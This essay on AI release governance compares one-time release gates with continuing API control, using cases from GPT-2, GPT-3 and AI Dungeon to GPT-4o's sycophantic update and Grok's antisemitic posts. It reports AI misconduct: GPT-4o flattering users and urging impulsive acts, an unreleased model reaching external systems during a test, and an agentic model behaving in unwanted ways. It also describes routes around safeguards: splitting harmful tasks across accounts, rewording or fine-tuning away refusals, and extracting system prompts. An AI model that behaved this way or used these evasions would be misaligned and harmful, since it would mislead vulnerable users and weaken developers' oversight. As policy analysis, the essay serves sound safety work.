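# Continuous API control and the one-time release decision in frontier AI governance

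## What release means when a model is served over an API

A trained large AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Together with a modest amount of ordinary software, the weights largely determine what the model produces for a given input. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware, train it further and change how it behaves. A developer that wants the public to use its model can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Or it can keep the weights on its own machines, or a cloud partner's, and let customers send requests over the internet through an API (application programming interface). Chat apps such as ChatGPT work in much the same way but have an easier interface. A model accessed this way is called a served model.

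Release is the point at which people outside the developer can first use a model, and it can happen in two ways. When a developer publishes the weights, copies spread to machines the developer doesn't know about, and it cannot recall them. When it opens an API, outsiders get the model's answers but no copy of the model, which researchers call structured access. The developer can monitor requests, refuse some users, replace the model, or shut the service down. Company documents mostly use the word "deployment". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes external deployment, which ranges from a private trial with a few organisations to a public launch, from internal deployment, which is use by Google's own employees. Only external deployment is release as defined here.

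Developers have mostly written their safety rules around the moment of release, and so have many legislators. These rules are based on the claim that release is the natural time to intervene and decide whether a model is safe enough. This is close to self-evident for open weights, since the developer has no later chance to intervene, but much less obvious for a served model. The claim can be tested against nine cases from 2019 to 2026, including an update that a developer withdrew, a suspension on government orders, a breach by models that nobody meant to release, and a deployment that the developer says it cannot reach.

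### What a request passes through

How much a developer can still do after release depends on the systems between the customer and the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* surveys the safeguards that the Forum's members, the large AI developers, use or are studying, including most of these systems.

Before a customer can send a request, the developer decides what to require for an account, such as a payment card, proof of identity, or a description of the intended work. Strict identity checks make it harder for someone to open new accounts after losing one. They also allow tiered access, where vetted users get capabilities that others do not. The Forum's example is a verified medical researcher who gets a version of the model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, for work on vaccines.

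The developer can also set rate limits, which cap how many requests an account may send in a minute or a day. Providers need these caps to share out computing capacity, but the caps also limit how much one customer can extract before anybody notices. If the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools, the developer can restrict its network access, cap its calls to other services, limit how long it works unattended, or require a human to approve code before it runs.

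The request then goes to a classifier, a separate model that checks it for signs of misuse. The simplest version is an ordinary language model prompted to classify text as harmful or not. It is easy to set up, but running it on every request is expensive and adds delay. A developer can instead train a classifier for the purpose, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic generated the training examples from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, and the classifiers held up against universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across the board) through thousands of hours of attempts by human testers. Linear probes, small classifiers that use the numbers inside the model as it computes an answer, are cheaper still, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new model. The Forum notes that users can get around language models prompted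 to act as classifiers by splitting a harmful task into steps that each look innocent, or by spreading the steps over several accounts.

The request then reaches the model, which may refuse it. Developers train the model to refuse, using examples of requests to decline and human or AI feedback on its answers. This training changes the model's behaviour but does not remove the underlying capability, so a clever rewording can sometimes elicit it, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo the refusals altogether. If the model answers, classifiers can check the text as it is generated and cut it off midway.

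The developer can also review its logs after the model has responded. This can reveal patterns that no check on a single request would find, and it shows the developer what its classifiers miss. Human reviewers handle ambiguous cases better than software does, but they are far slower, and customers may not want strangers reading their requests. For users with sensitive or classified work, the Forum suggests that controlling access without detailed monitoring may be better, so developers could have the least visibility into some of their most consequential customers.

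The developer can act on what it finds in the logs by ending a session, suspending an account or, in severe cases, calling the police. It can also change the service for all users. The version of Anthropic's safety policy in force in 2025 set out escalating steps for a model whose required safeguards were not ready: blocking certain responses, handing a whole subject area to a weaker model, making the monitoring more sensitive and, if those were not enough, replacing the model with a less capable one. Such steps, when taken after release, are called deployment corrections.

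Of these controls, only the refusals remain when the weights are published, and a few dozen training examples can remove them. People who download a model can choose whether to add their own classifiers. Google says it guards weights because, once they are out, others may remove any safeguard trained into the model or running alongside it.

### The case for deciding at release

A release gate is a rule that forbids release until specified tests and safeguards are in place. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended this kind of gate to all frontier developers.

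*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies, which are published policies specifying which capabilities require which safeguards. It identified nine common elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and a testing schedule. Nine frameworks had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had both, and Cohere had neither.

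Developers' conditions for deployment vary considerably in strictness. Amazon committed not to deploy a model over its threshold until adequate safeguards existed. Meta's rule for a high-risk model was "Do not release". xAI allowed a model's release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. G42 required only that deployment "must be restricted". At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk, so the people who decide whether to release the product also want to ship it.

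Google's current framework, version 3.1 of April 2026, has perhaps the clearest procedure. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, such as by substantially helping with high-impact cyberattacks. Before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, staff test how close it comes to each level. If it reaches one, they build safeguards, attack those safeguards themselves, and estimate the remaining risk. They must also write a safety case, an argument that the danger is acceptably low, which others can check. External deployment may follow "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". Google may skip the capability tests for a small trial with trusted testers if the same internal body accepts the risk. For misuse risks, Google requires the safeguards only for external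 deployment, not for internal use or further development, which makes sense if the danger lies in what outsiders will do with the model.

The main reason to make the release decision before launch is that refusing is easier then. No customer has built a product on the model yet, and no hospital or bank uses it daily. The developer loses time in a delay and perhaps its lead over a competitor, but nobody loses anything they already rely on. Testers can finish their work on a model that isn't changing, and a launch date sets a deadline for the evidence and makes a particular person answerable for it. Deciding before release also keeps the burden on the developer to show that the model is safe enough, whereas after release, in practice, somebody else has to show that it is not.

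A stronger reason is that some harms cannot be corrected afterward. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability most closely only if the danger meets five tests, one of which is that the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable". It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If a model helps someone make and spread a pathogen, suspending their account the following week does not undo the harm. An advocate of the gate can accept every claim made for API controls and still hold that, for this class of danger, the decision has to be made before the model is served.

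### The case for deciding continuously

The opposing view is that release remains an open decision for as long as the model is served. Each day the developer chooses whether to keep serving it, to whom, and with what safeguards, and changing nothing is also a choice. On this view, the developer makes the first of these decisions on launch day, when it knows least.

Much of the support for this comes from the companies that decide whether to release models. OpenAI treats any one-time test of a model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better tools and techniques to get more out of the same model. If that is right, a release decision relies on an estimate that OpenAI expects to be too low. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its duties under Californian and European law, still bars the release of a model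 whose remaining risk is too high. But the company adds that monitoring after deployment addresses many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, better than testing beforehand. An influence operation consists of many unremarkable requests, so there is little to test until somebody runs one.

Developers also repeat safety assessments when circumstances change. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a new assessment when a significant change in conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or publishing its weights, invalidates the previous one. Google reassesses a new version if its capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier argument for safety. Google also considers what competing models already offer when it judges whether a risk is acceptable, so that judgment can change even if the model stays the same.

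Anthropic has gone furthest in loosening the link between risk review and release. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each new release. The reports cover all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. A launch still triggers a separate analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks the company has already analysed in public. Anthropic's stated reason for the change is competition, so the change should not be read as a finding that periodic review works better. The company argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. It now says it cannot commit on its own to the standards it recommends for the whole industry. It does promise to delay development and deployment as needed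 if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The 2026 policy therefore provides for more regular review but weaker restrictions on release.

An episode inside OpenAI offers evidence for both sides. The company had built a model to work on its own for very long stretches, and gave staff limited, monitored access to it. OpenAI reports that the model then behaved in unwanted ways that existing evaluations had not caught. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under continued monitoring. Monitoring had caught what testing before use had missed, as critics of a single release decision would predict. But monitoring worked because the only people with access were a small number of the company's own staff. A defender of gates could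 fairly reply that the episode supports having more of them, each allowing slightly wider access than the last.

Release may come too late as a checkpoint. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development for models at its highest threshold, "Critical". After an unreleased model reached external systems during a test, the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. By November, OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models inside and outside the company, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported.

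### Four questions for each case

The disagreement depends largely on how quickly a developer can detect and correct a fault. Suppose a faulty model does harm at a steady rate while it is available. The total harm is then that rate multiplied by the time it takes to detect and correct the fault. If a developer can keep that time short, a mistaken release does little harm, and months of extra testing may not be worth the delay. This calculation does not apply when the harm comes as a single event, where monitoring helps only if it prevents the event. The same API could therefore justify a lenient release standard for the risk of bad advice and a very strict one for the risk of biological weapons.

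When a model has caused trouble, the useful questions are who could see the problem, who could act on it, how long it took to detect and correct, and what nobody could undo.

A developer that keeps logs can still miss misuse. It may store every request and read almost none of them, and misuse spread over many accounts can look like ordinary traffic in each. OpenAI lists complaints from users, regulators and the press, along with its own monitoring, among the ways it expects to learn of safety incidents. The party that notices a problem is not always able to act on it. A user can stop using a model but cannot withdraw it, while a cloud provider or a government may have power over a service without being able to see its traffic.

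Detection and correction are worth timing separately because they can be slow for different reasons. A subtle fault can go unnoticed for weeks and then take an afternoon to fix. An obvious fault can remain because customers depend on the model, or because nobody has decided who has the authority to withdraw it. Detection time starts when the fault goes live, not when the developer first hears of it.

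Withdrawing a served model stops new answers but cannot recall old ones or undo their effects. An attacker still has any data stolen with the model's help, and any program written with it still runs. A competitor may also have trained its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, and the first developer's controls do not extend to that model.

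## GPT-2 and GPT-3: from publishing weights to serving a model

During 2019, OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in four steps, starting with a small version and ending with the full model. In June 2020, sixteen months after the first of those releases, it offered GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, through an API and kept the weights private. Other companies already sold AI through APIs, but doing so with a leading research model was unusual because AI researchers expected one another to publish such models in full.

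### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) and could continue almost any opening with a page of plausible prose, though a good sample often took a few tries. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced the model but released only a version with 124 million parameters. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement, listed the uses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It conceded that some researchers could already reproduce the work, but expected that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do.

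In May the company called its plan "staged release" and published a second, larger model. It wanted to use the time between stages to learn how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, whether anyone was misusing the versions already released, and how soon others would publish something similar. It also shared the larger versions privately with research partners.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
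|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Fears of misuse, but no evidence from use yet |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI of replicating GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse |

The partners' results were mixed. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, and said such results made it more cautious. By November the credibility scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the May model, 6.72 for the August model and 6.91 for the full one. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full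 model's text, although the company had said in August that a detector in real use would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

OpenAI's finding of no strong evidence of misuse was limited by what it could observe. People ran GPT-2 on their own machines, so OpenAI could look only for outside traces, such as online discussion or published code, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. If it had found serious misuse of the August model, it could have cancelled the November release, but it could not have recalled the August model. Staged release split one irreversible decision into four smaller ones, each still irreversible, which gave OpenAI three chances to stop before it released the full model.

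### Why replication weakened the plan

Staged release also required everyone else who could build such a model to hold back. Some did. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, chose not to release a large GPT-2 model. But Toby Shevlane interviewed many of those involved for his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, and found that a large number of people had to cooperate.

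In May 2019 a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news. The team held back its largest version but published the training code. Researchers could get the large model by emailing the lead author, Rowan Zellers, who vetted them by searching for their names on Google. Zellers disagreed with OpenAI about where the risk lay. "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it", he told Shevlane. He argued that researchers needed to study a model to build defences against it.

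The following month Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. A call with OpenAI didn't change it, but a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of very advanced AI, then persuaded him with a different argument. The researcher argued that GPT-2 itself was probably not very dangerous, but that people in the field needed a habit of respecting one another's caution before somebody built something dangerous. Leahy kept his copy private. The choice mattered less than it first appeared, because his copy was weaker than the smallest model OpenAI had already published, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

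In August two computer science students at Brown University published the weights of a working copy with 1.5 billion parameters. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues' *OpenGPT-2* puts the computing cost at about $50,000 and says the two had no earlier experience with language models. Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September and asked users to avoid harmful uses, though its own researchers said the request had no legal force. All these projects ran on Google's cloud, and Google gave Leahy and the Brown students free computing time. One of the students told Shevlane that Google had a commercial interest in showing off its chips. OpenAI's plan therefore depended on the restraint of students, competitors and a hardware supplier with an interest in replication.

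OpenAI released the full model in November anyway, saying that it wanted to give the field a complete test case. An employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) had collected opinions from the field in August. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, thought that withholding the model had slowed work on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, saw little benefit in withholding a model so easy to copy, but thought the precedent might be useful later. The cost of training a model of GPT-2's class has since fallen to around $20, according to Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*.

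### The GPT-3 API

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. According to Shevlane, OpenAI staff built its API in early 2020 so that more colleagues could try the company's large models, not as a safety measure. They soon realised that the API might become a product, and that this would also please Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before.

When it launched the API on 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Sales would pay for its research. Few organisations could run such large models themselves, so an API would make them available to smaller companies. An API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse. OpenAI said it was hard to predict what people would do with the models, and thought it "inherently safer" to widen access gradually than to publish the weights and be unable to adjust access later.

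Customers had to apply to join a private trial, and any application they built had to pass a review before it went live. OpenAI asked what the application did, how risky it was, who would use it, and how its maker planned to deal with misuse. The company was most wary of open-ended applications that let users generate large amounts of text on any subject. A maker could improve the chances of approval by limiting the length of outputs, filtering them, restricting the subject or having a person check the results. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of chatbots. OpenAI wanted to avoid open-ended ones, but its documentation suggested it would probably accept one confined to mathematics questions. OpenAI also said it would cut off applications that caused harm, or whose makers had done too little to prevent it.

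OpenAI had therefore moved much of its scrutiny from the model to its uses. It still required approval before release, but it now reviewed each application, and approval was not final.

### The first uses of retained control

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the Utah startup Latitude, launched in December 2019 on the published weights of GPT-2. Players soon noticed that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and OpenAI had no technical means of stopping this. In July 2020 Latitude moved the game to GPT-3, so players' requests now went through a service that OpenAI controlled. But WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that OpenAI did not require Latitude to use the content filters it required of most customers.

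OpenAI said it discovered in April 2021, through a new monitoring system, that players were prompting the game for sexual stories about children. OpenAI demanded immediate action. Latitude hurriedly introduced a filter that wrongly flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Many players were furious about the errors and the prospect of staff reading their private stories. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filter.

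Latitude's own account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, describes a choice between building a filter very quickly and accepting OpenAI's, which also blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude believed that OpenAI might shut the game down. Latitude's automated system banned some players by mistake. Because both Latitude's additional training data and OpenAI's original model contained unsafe material, the model also produced unsafe text unprompted, and other players lost their accounts over it. Techdirt reported that in August the two companies agreed to send requests caught by OpenAI's filter to Latitude's own models instead of stopping the game. Latitude later changed its main AI supplier.

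The case supports continuing control, with some large qualifications. OpenAI could force a change within weeks, which it could never have done while the game ran on GPT-2. But the game had been using GPT-3 for about nine months before OpenAI's monitoring caught the problem, and players had complained publicly about similar output long before that. OpenAI had been able to monitor the game since the move to the API but had not done so from the start. Its intervention also hurt innocent players, and it had no control where Latitude used its own models or another supplier's.

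OpenAI also acted where the harm was harder to identify. In September 2021 it told the game developer Jason Rohrer that he could no longer use GPT-3 for Project December, a service for creating custom chatbots that one man had used to imitate his dead fiancée. Futurism attributed the decision to fear of potential misuse, while a columnist at The Next Web (2021) defended OpenAI's right not to support the project. Rohrer called the company unimaginative, but he needed its permission to keep using GPT-3. He could have kept running GPT-2 without OpenAI's approval because its weights were public.

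After two years of running the API, OpenAI had learned that its original fears were too narrow. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found promotions for dubious medical products and users acting out racist fantasies. It had limited the length of outputs because it expected long misleading articles, then found in a trial that the limits hardly affected violations. It also admitted to responding slowly where it had no clear policy. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, but its admissions of error make the account more credible. They are also good evidence against relying on a single decision before launch, since a review in 2020 would have concentrated on the wrong kinds of misuse.

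### Shevlane's argument for structured access

Shevlane developed the case for keeping models behind an API into a general theory. He starts from the fact that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that writes text or classifies images. A developer that publishes the file gives away both, but one that runs the model for its users can share the tool without the file.

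He then argues that a developer cannot make a published model safe by withholding part of it. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. The model was not useful without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. No amount of published information would have enabled the good uses while preventing the bad ones. Recipients can also pass information on, and the developer cannot take it back.

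A developer that wants to prevent some uses therefore needs use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering the model or building their own copy to escape those rules. Shevlane thinks both are possible in principle on a user's own computer, for example by encrypting the weights, but much easier when the model stays on the developer's machines. By this standard, GPT-2 was not an example of structured access, because its smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and anyone could retrain them.

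The reproduction controls must also withstand theft and leaks. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights afterward, but they leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

The Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that people can change a technology early on, when they don't yet know what to change, but learn its effects only once it has become too hard to change. The strongest part of Shevlane's argument in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* is that structured access weakens this dilemma, because a developer that sees serious harm can withdraw the model or narrow what it does.

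This answers only part of the dilemma, since changing a service disrupts the customers who build on it, as Latitude's players discovered. Structured access also helps only if users can't get an equivalent model elsewhere. Shevlane accepts this condition and argues that GPT-3 met it because of its size. Training GPT-3 took over a hundred times as much computation as training GPT-2, and as of February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained it, nobody had published an equivalent. He argues that OpenAI did not need a monopoly, so long as every other developer of a similar model also restricted access to it. After later open-weight releases, that condition no longer held for many capabilities.

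### Objections and replies

The obvious objection to the API was that it concentrated power in OpenAI, which decided who could use GPT-3 and for what, while also profiting from selling access. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, a major investor, for use in Microsoft's own products. This gave Microsoft a kind of access that outside researchers did not have.

Shevlane replies that governments can set the rules and leave developers to apply them, just as shops enforce age limits on alcohol. He also doubts that publishing weights spreads power, because it lets each user run the model but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it. And some tools mainly help people who already have authority. If everyone could buy handcuffs, the police would still make the arrests, and an employee can't put the boss under AI surveillance. These are fair reasons not to assume that open weights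 are democratic, but they don't show that an API is democratic either. Shevlane concedes that users gain a collective say only if somebody outside the company has authority over access, and with GPT-3, OpenAI made the access decisions itself.

Researchers had the more practical complaint that they could send GPT-3 text and read its answers but could not examine its weights. They also depended on OpenAI for access. Its academic programme received tens of thousands of applications, started with very few researchers, and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. Shevlane points out that outsiders still produced useful studies of GPT-3's biases and truthfulness, and that OpenAI later let users fine-tune the model. He proposes going further by letting researchers send in code for the developer to run on the model's internals, or study copies saved at different points in training. This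 would meet much of the technical objection if the developer agreed to it.

That proviso matters because a researcher who embarrasses the developer might lose access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised this problem for staged release and suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Shevlane similarly suggests that a trusted third party, and eventually governments, could decide which applications to allow. Either arrangement would also make API users less dependent on one company's judgement than Rohrer and Latitude had been. The judgements would still be difficult. In November 2021 OpenAI banned adult content from the API altogether because its systems could not reliably separate harmful uses from acceptable ones (OpenAI, 2021), and an independent board would have had to work with the same systems.

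### What developers still use in 2026

Much of the GPT-3 arrangement is now ordinary practice, including usage policies, rate limits and account closures. Today's classifiers developed from its content filters, and tiered access developed from its vetting of customers.

Developers still use staged release too, but mostly in the form of the 2020 private trial, where the developer widens access to the same model in stages. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were launched this way. The 2019 method of publishing successively larger sets of weights suits served models less well, since the developer of a served model can narrow access again if a stage goes badly. The proposals to move the release decision outside the company have had less influence on OpenAI's own framework, under which the chief executive or a delegate still makes the final decision.

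## GPT-4o: an update withdrawn after release

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. In its first year, OpenAI issued five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Each involved new training, which changed the weights behind a product people were already using. An update in April 2025 made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

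### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and much more detailed of its two post-mortems. The company said little about the change because it expected users to find the update subtle. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality" but admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) had reported this admission by Saturday.

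Users complained right away. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The company monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and late on Sunday night staff edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. This is the quickest repair available because it requires no retraining. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted both the old and new prompts. The old one, as quoted by Fortune (2025), instructed the model to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, doubted that new instructions could fully fix the problem, because the flattery had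 already been trained into the weights.

On Monday 28 April OpenAI started replacing the weights with an earlier version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the earlier model by Tuesday morning and paying users were due to get it later that day.

The episode therefore lasted about five days, three of which OpenAI spent noticing the fault and deciding what to do. That was much faster than the nine months OpenAI took to catch the problem in AI Dungeon. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a short-lived fault could reach many people.

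### What the tests had shown

In the later stages of training, OpenAI has a model write answers, rates them with several reward signals, and trains the model to produce answers that rate well. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases where the memory feature made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

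Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good before launch, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who received it liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users were also more likely to come back daily to this version, known internally as HH.

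The expert testers, who talk to each new model at length to get a sense of how it behaves, objected to the update. Some said that it "felt" slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

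OpenAI had to choose between favourable test results and the impressions of a few employees. It relied on the test results, and later described this as "the wrong call". The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because a company that stopped a launch over every vague concern would rarely release anything. However, the A/B test was poor evidence about this fault, because it measured whether users approved of the model, and training had pushed the model too far towards winning approval. A larger test of the same kind might have made HH look even better.

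OpenAI could have caught the fault before release. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. But OpenAI had no launch test to enforce the rule. Better pre-release checks would probably have stopped this update, so the case is weaker evidence than it first seems that developers can discover such problems only in use.

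### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to a version from late March that employees called GG, which was also somewhat sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, a less flattering model.

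In March, Altman and other leaders were already receiving odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update cannot account for all of these cases, because at least one of the people who died had begun discussing suicide with the chatbot in March.

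OpenAI corrected the obvious fault in five days and the subtler one in about five months. Its monitoring relied heavily on complaints, but some of the people at greatest risk were writing to the chief executive to praise their conversations instead of complaining.

### Gates for updates

O'Brien, Ee and Williams warned in *Deployment corrections* (2023) that a stream of incremental updates could be dangerous if developers did not assess each one before deployment. OpenAI assessed the GPT-4o update, but less thoroughly than it would have a major new model. It used red teaming (having people attack a model to find weaknesses) and tests for severe risks, such as bioweapons, only on potentially frontier models and risky new products.

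More of those tests would not have helped. A model can flatter its users without being any better at designing a pathogen, so the update could have stayed below every threshold in a typical safety framework. Google's rule of reassessing a new version when its capabilities have grown probably wouldn't have led to a review either, because the fault was in how the model treated its users.

In response, OpenAI said it would formally approve the model's behaviour before each launch and treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block one. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It added sycophancy to its evaluations, planned to sometimes let volunteers try an update before launch in an "alpha" phase, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Willison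 (2025), a software developer, had found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but likened the second to a good engineering report on an outage.

Most of these changes add checks before launch. OpenAI was able to reverse the failure because it still controlled the model, but it concluded that it should check more before launch, on the principle that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". This makes sense, because a company that can change a served model can also give everyone a new fault overnight. Someone running a downloaded model keeps the old version until they decide to replace it. OpenAI's API customers who had built on a dated version of GPT-4o had similar protection, while those using "chatgpt-4o-latest" got whichever version ChatGPT was running.

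Continuing control therefore adds release decisions more than it removes the need for them. Not every update needs an equally demanding check, though. If a developer releases several updates a year, testing each one for months would leave little time to use the results and would delay fixes. Being able to roll back an update can justify a lighter check for harms that build up slowly, but only if people are likely to notice those harms, and the users most affected by GG were pleased with it.

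### Grok and a change outside the model

A few months later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a worse failure, though it said it had not changed its model. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, it updated some of the code that prepares requests for Grok, its chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

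xAI said that the new code had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and ran experiments to find which instructions were responsible. They blamed three passages. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another to reply like a human and be engaging, and a third to understand the tone of a post and "Reflect that in your response", which it did when the post was hateful. If Pliny's extract is genuine, OpenAI had given GPT-4o a rather similar instruction.

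Wccftech quoted xAI as saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". If so, no test of the model alone would have prevented the failure. A gate would have had to cover the model together with its instructions and surrounding code, and staff would have had to repeat at least part of the test whenever they edited the instructions or code.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation. According to Maginative, Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". This suggests that the instructions brought out a weakness that tests of the model might have found. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called the account a flimsy excuse and pointed out that the revised instructions still encouraged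 politically incorrect claims if Grok had good evidence for them. xAI had enough control over the service to silence Grok everywhere within a day and delete the offensive replies, but by then people had read them and taken screenshots.

### A toolkit for corrections

Editing a prompt, restoring an older version and switching off a bot are all deployment corrections. Two years earlier, O'Brien and colleagues, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had described a range of such corrections, drawing on how cybersecurity teams respond to attacks. They were more concerned with catastrophes than with flattery, but the tools are much the same.

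| Type of correction | What a developer can do |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block a person or group, or serve only an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users, applications or calls to other software |
| Limits on capability | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can consider at once, remove fine-tuning, restrict autonomous work |
| Limits on use | Ban high-stakes applications, offer narrower versions, cut off tools such as web browsing |
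| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, power down its machines, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review |

A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company discovers that people are using its model to run agents that destabilise a small country's government. It cuts the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, but exempts approved customers such as emergency services and energy companies. Filters work better against dangers such as requests for a pathogen's design, where a single answer could be enough to cause harm.

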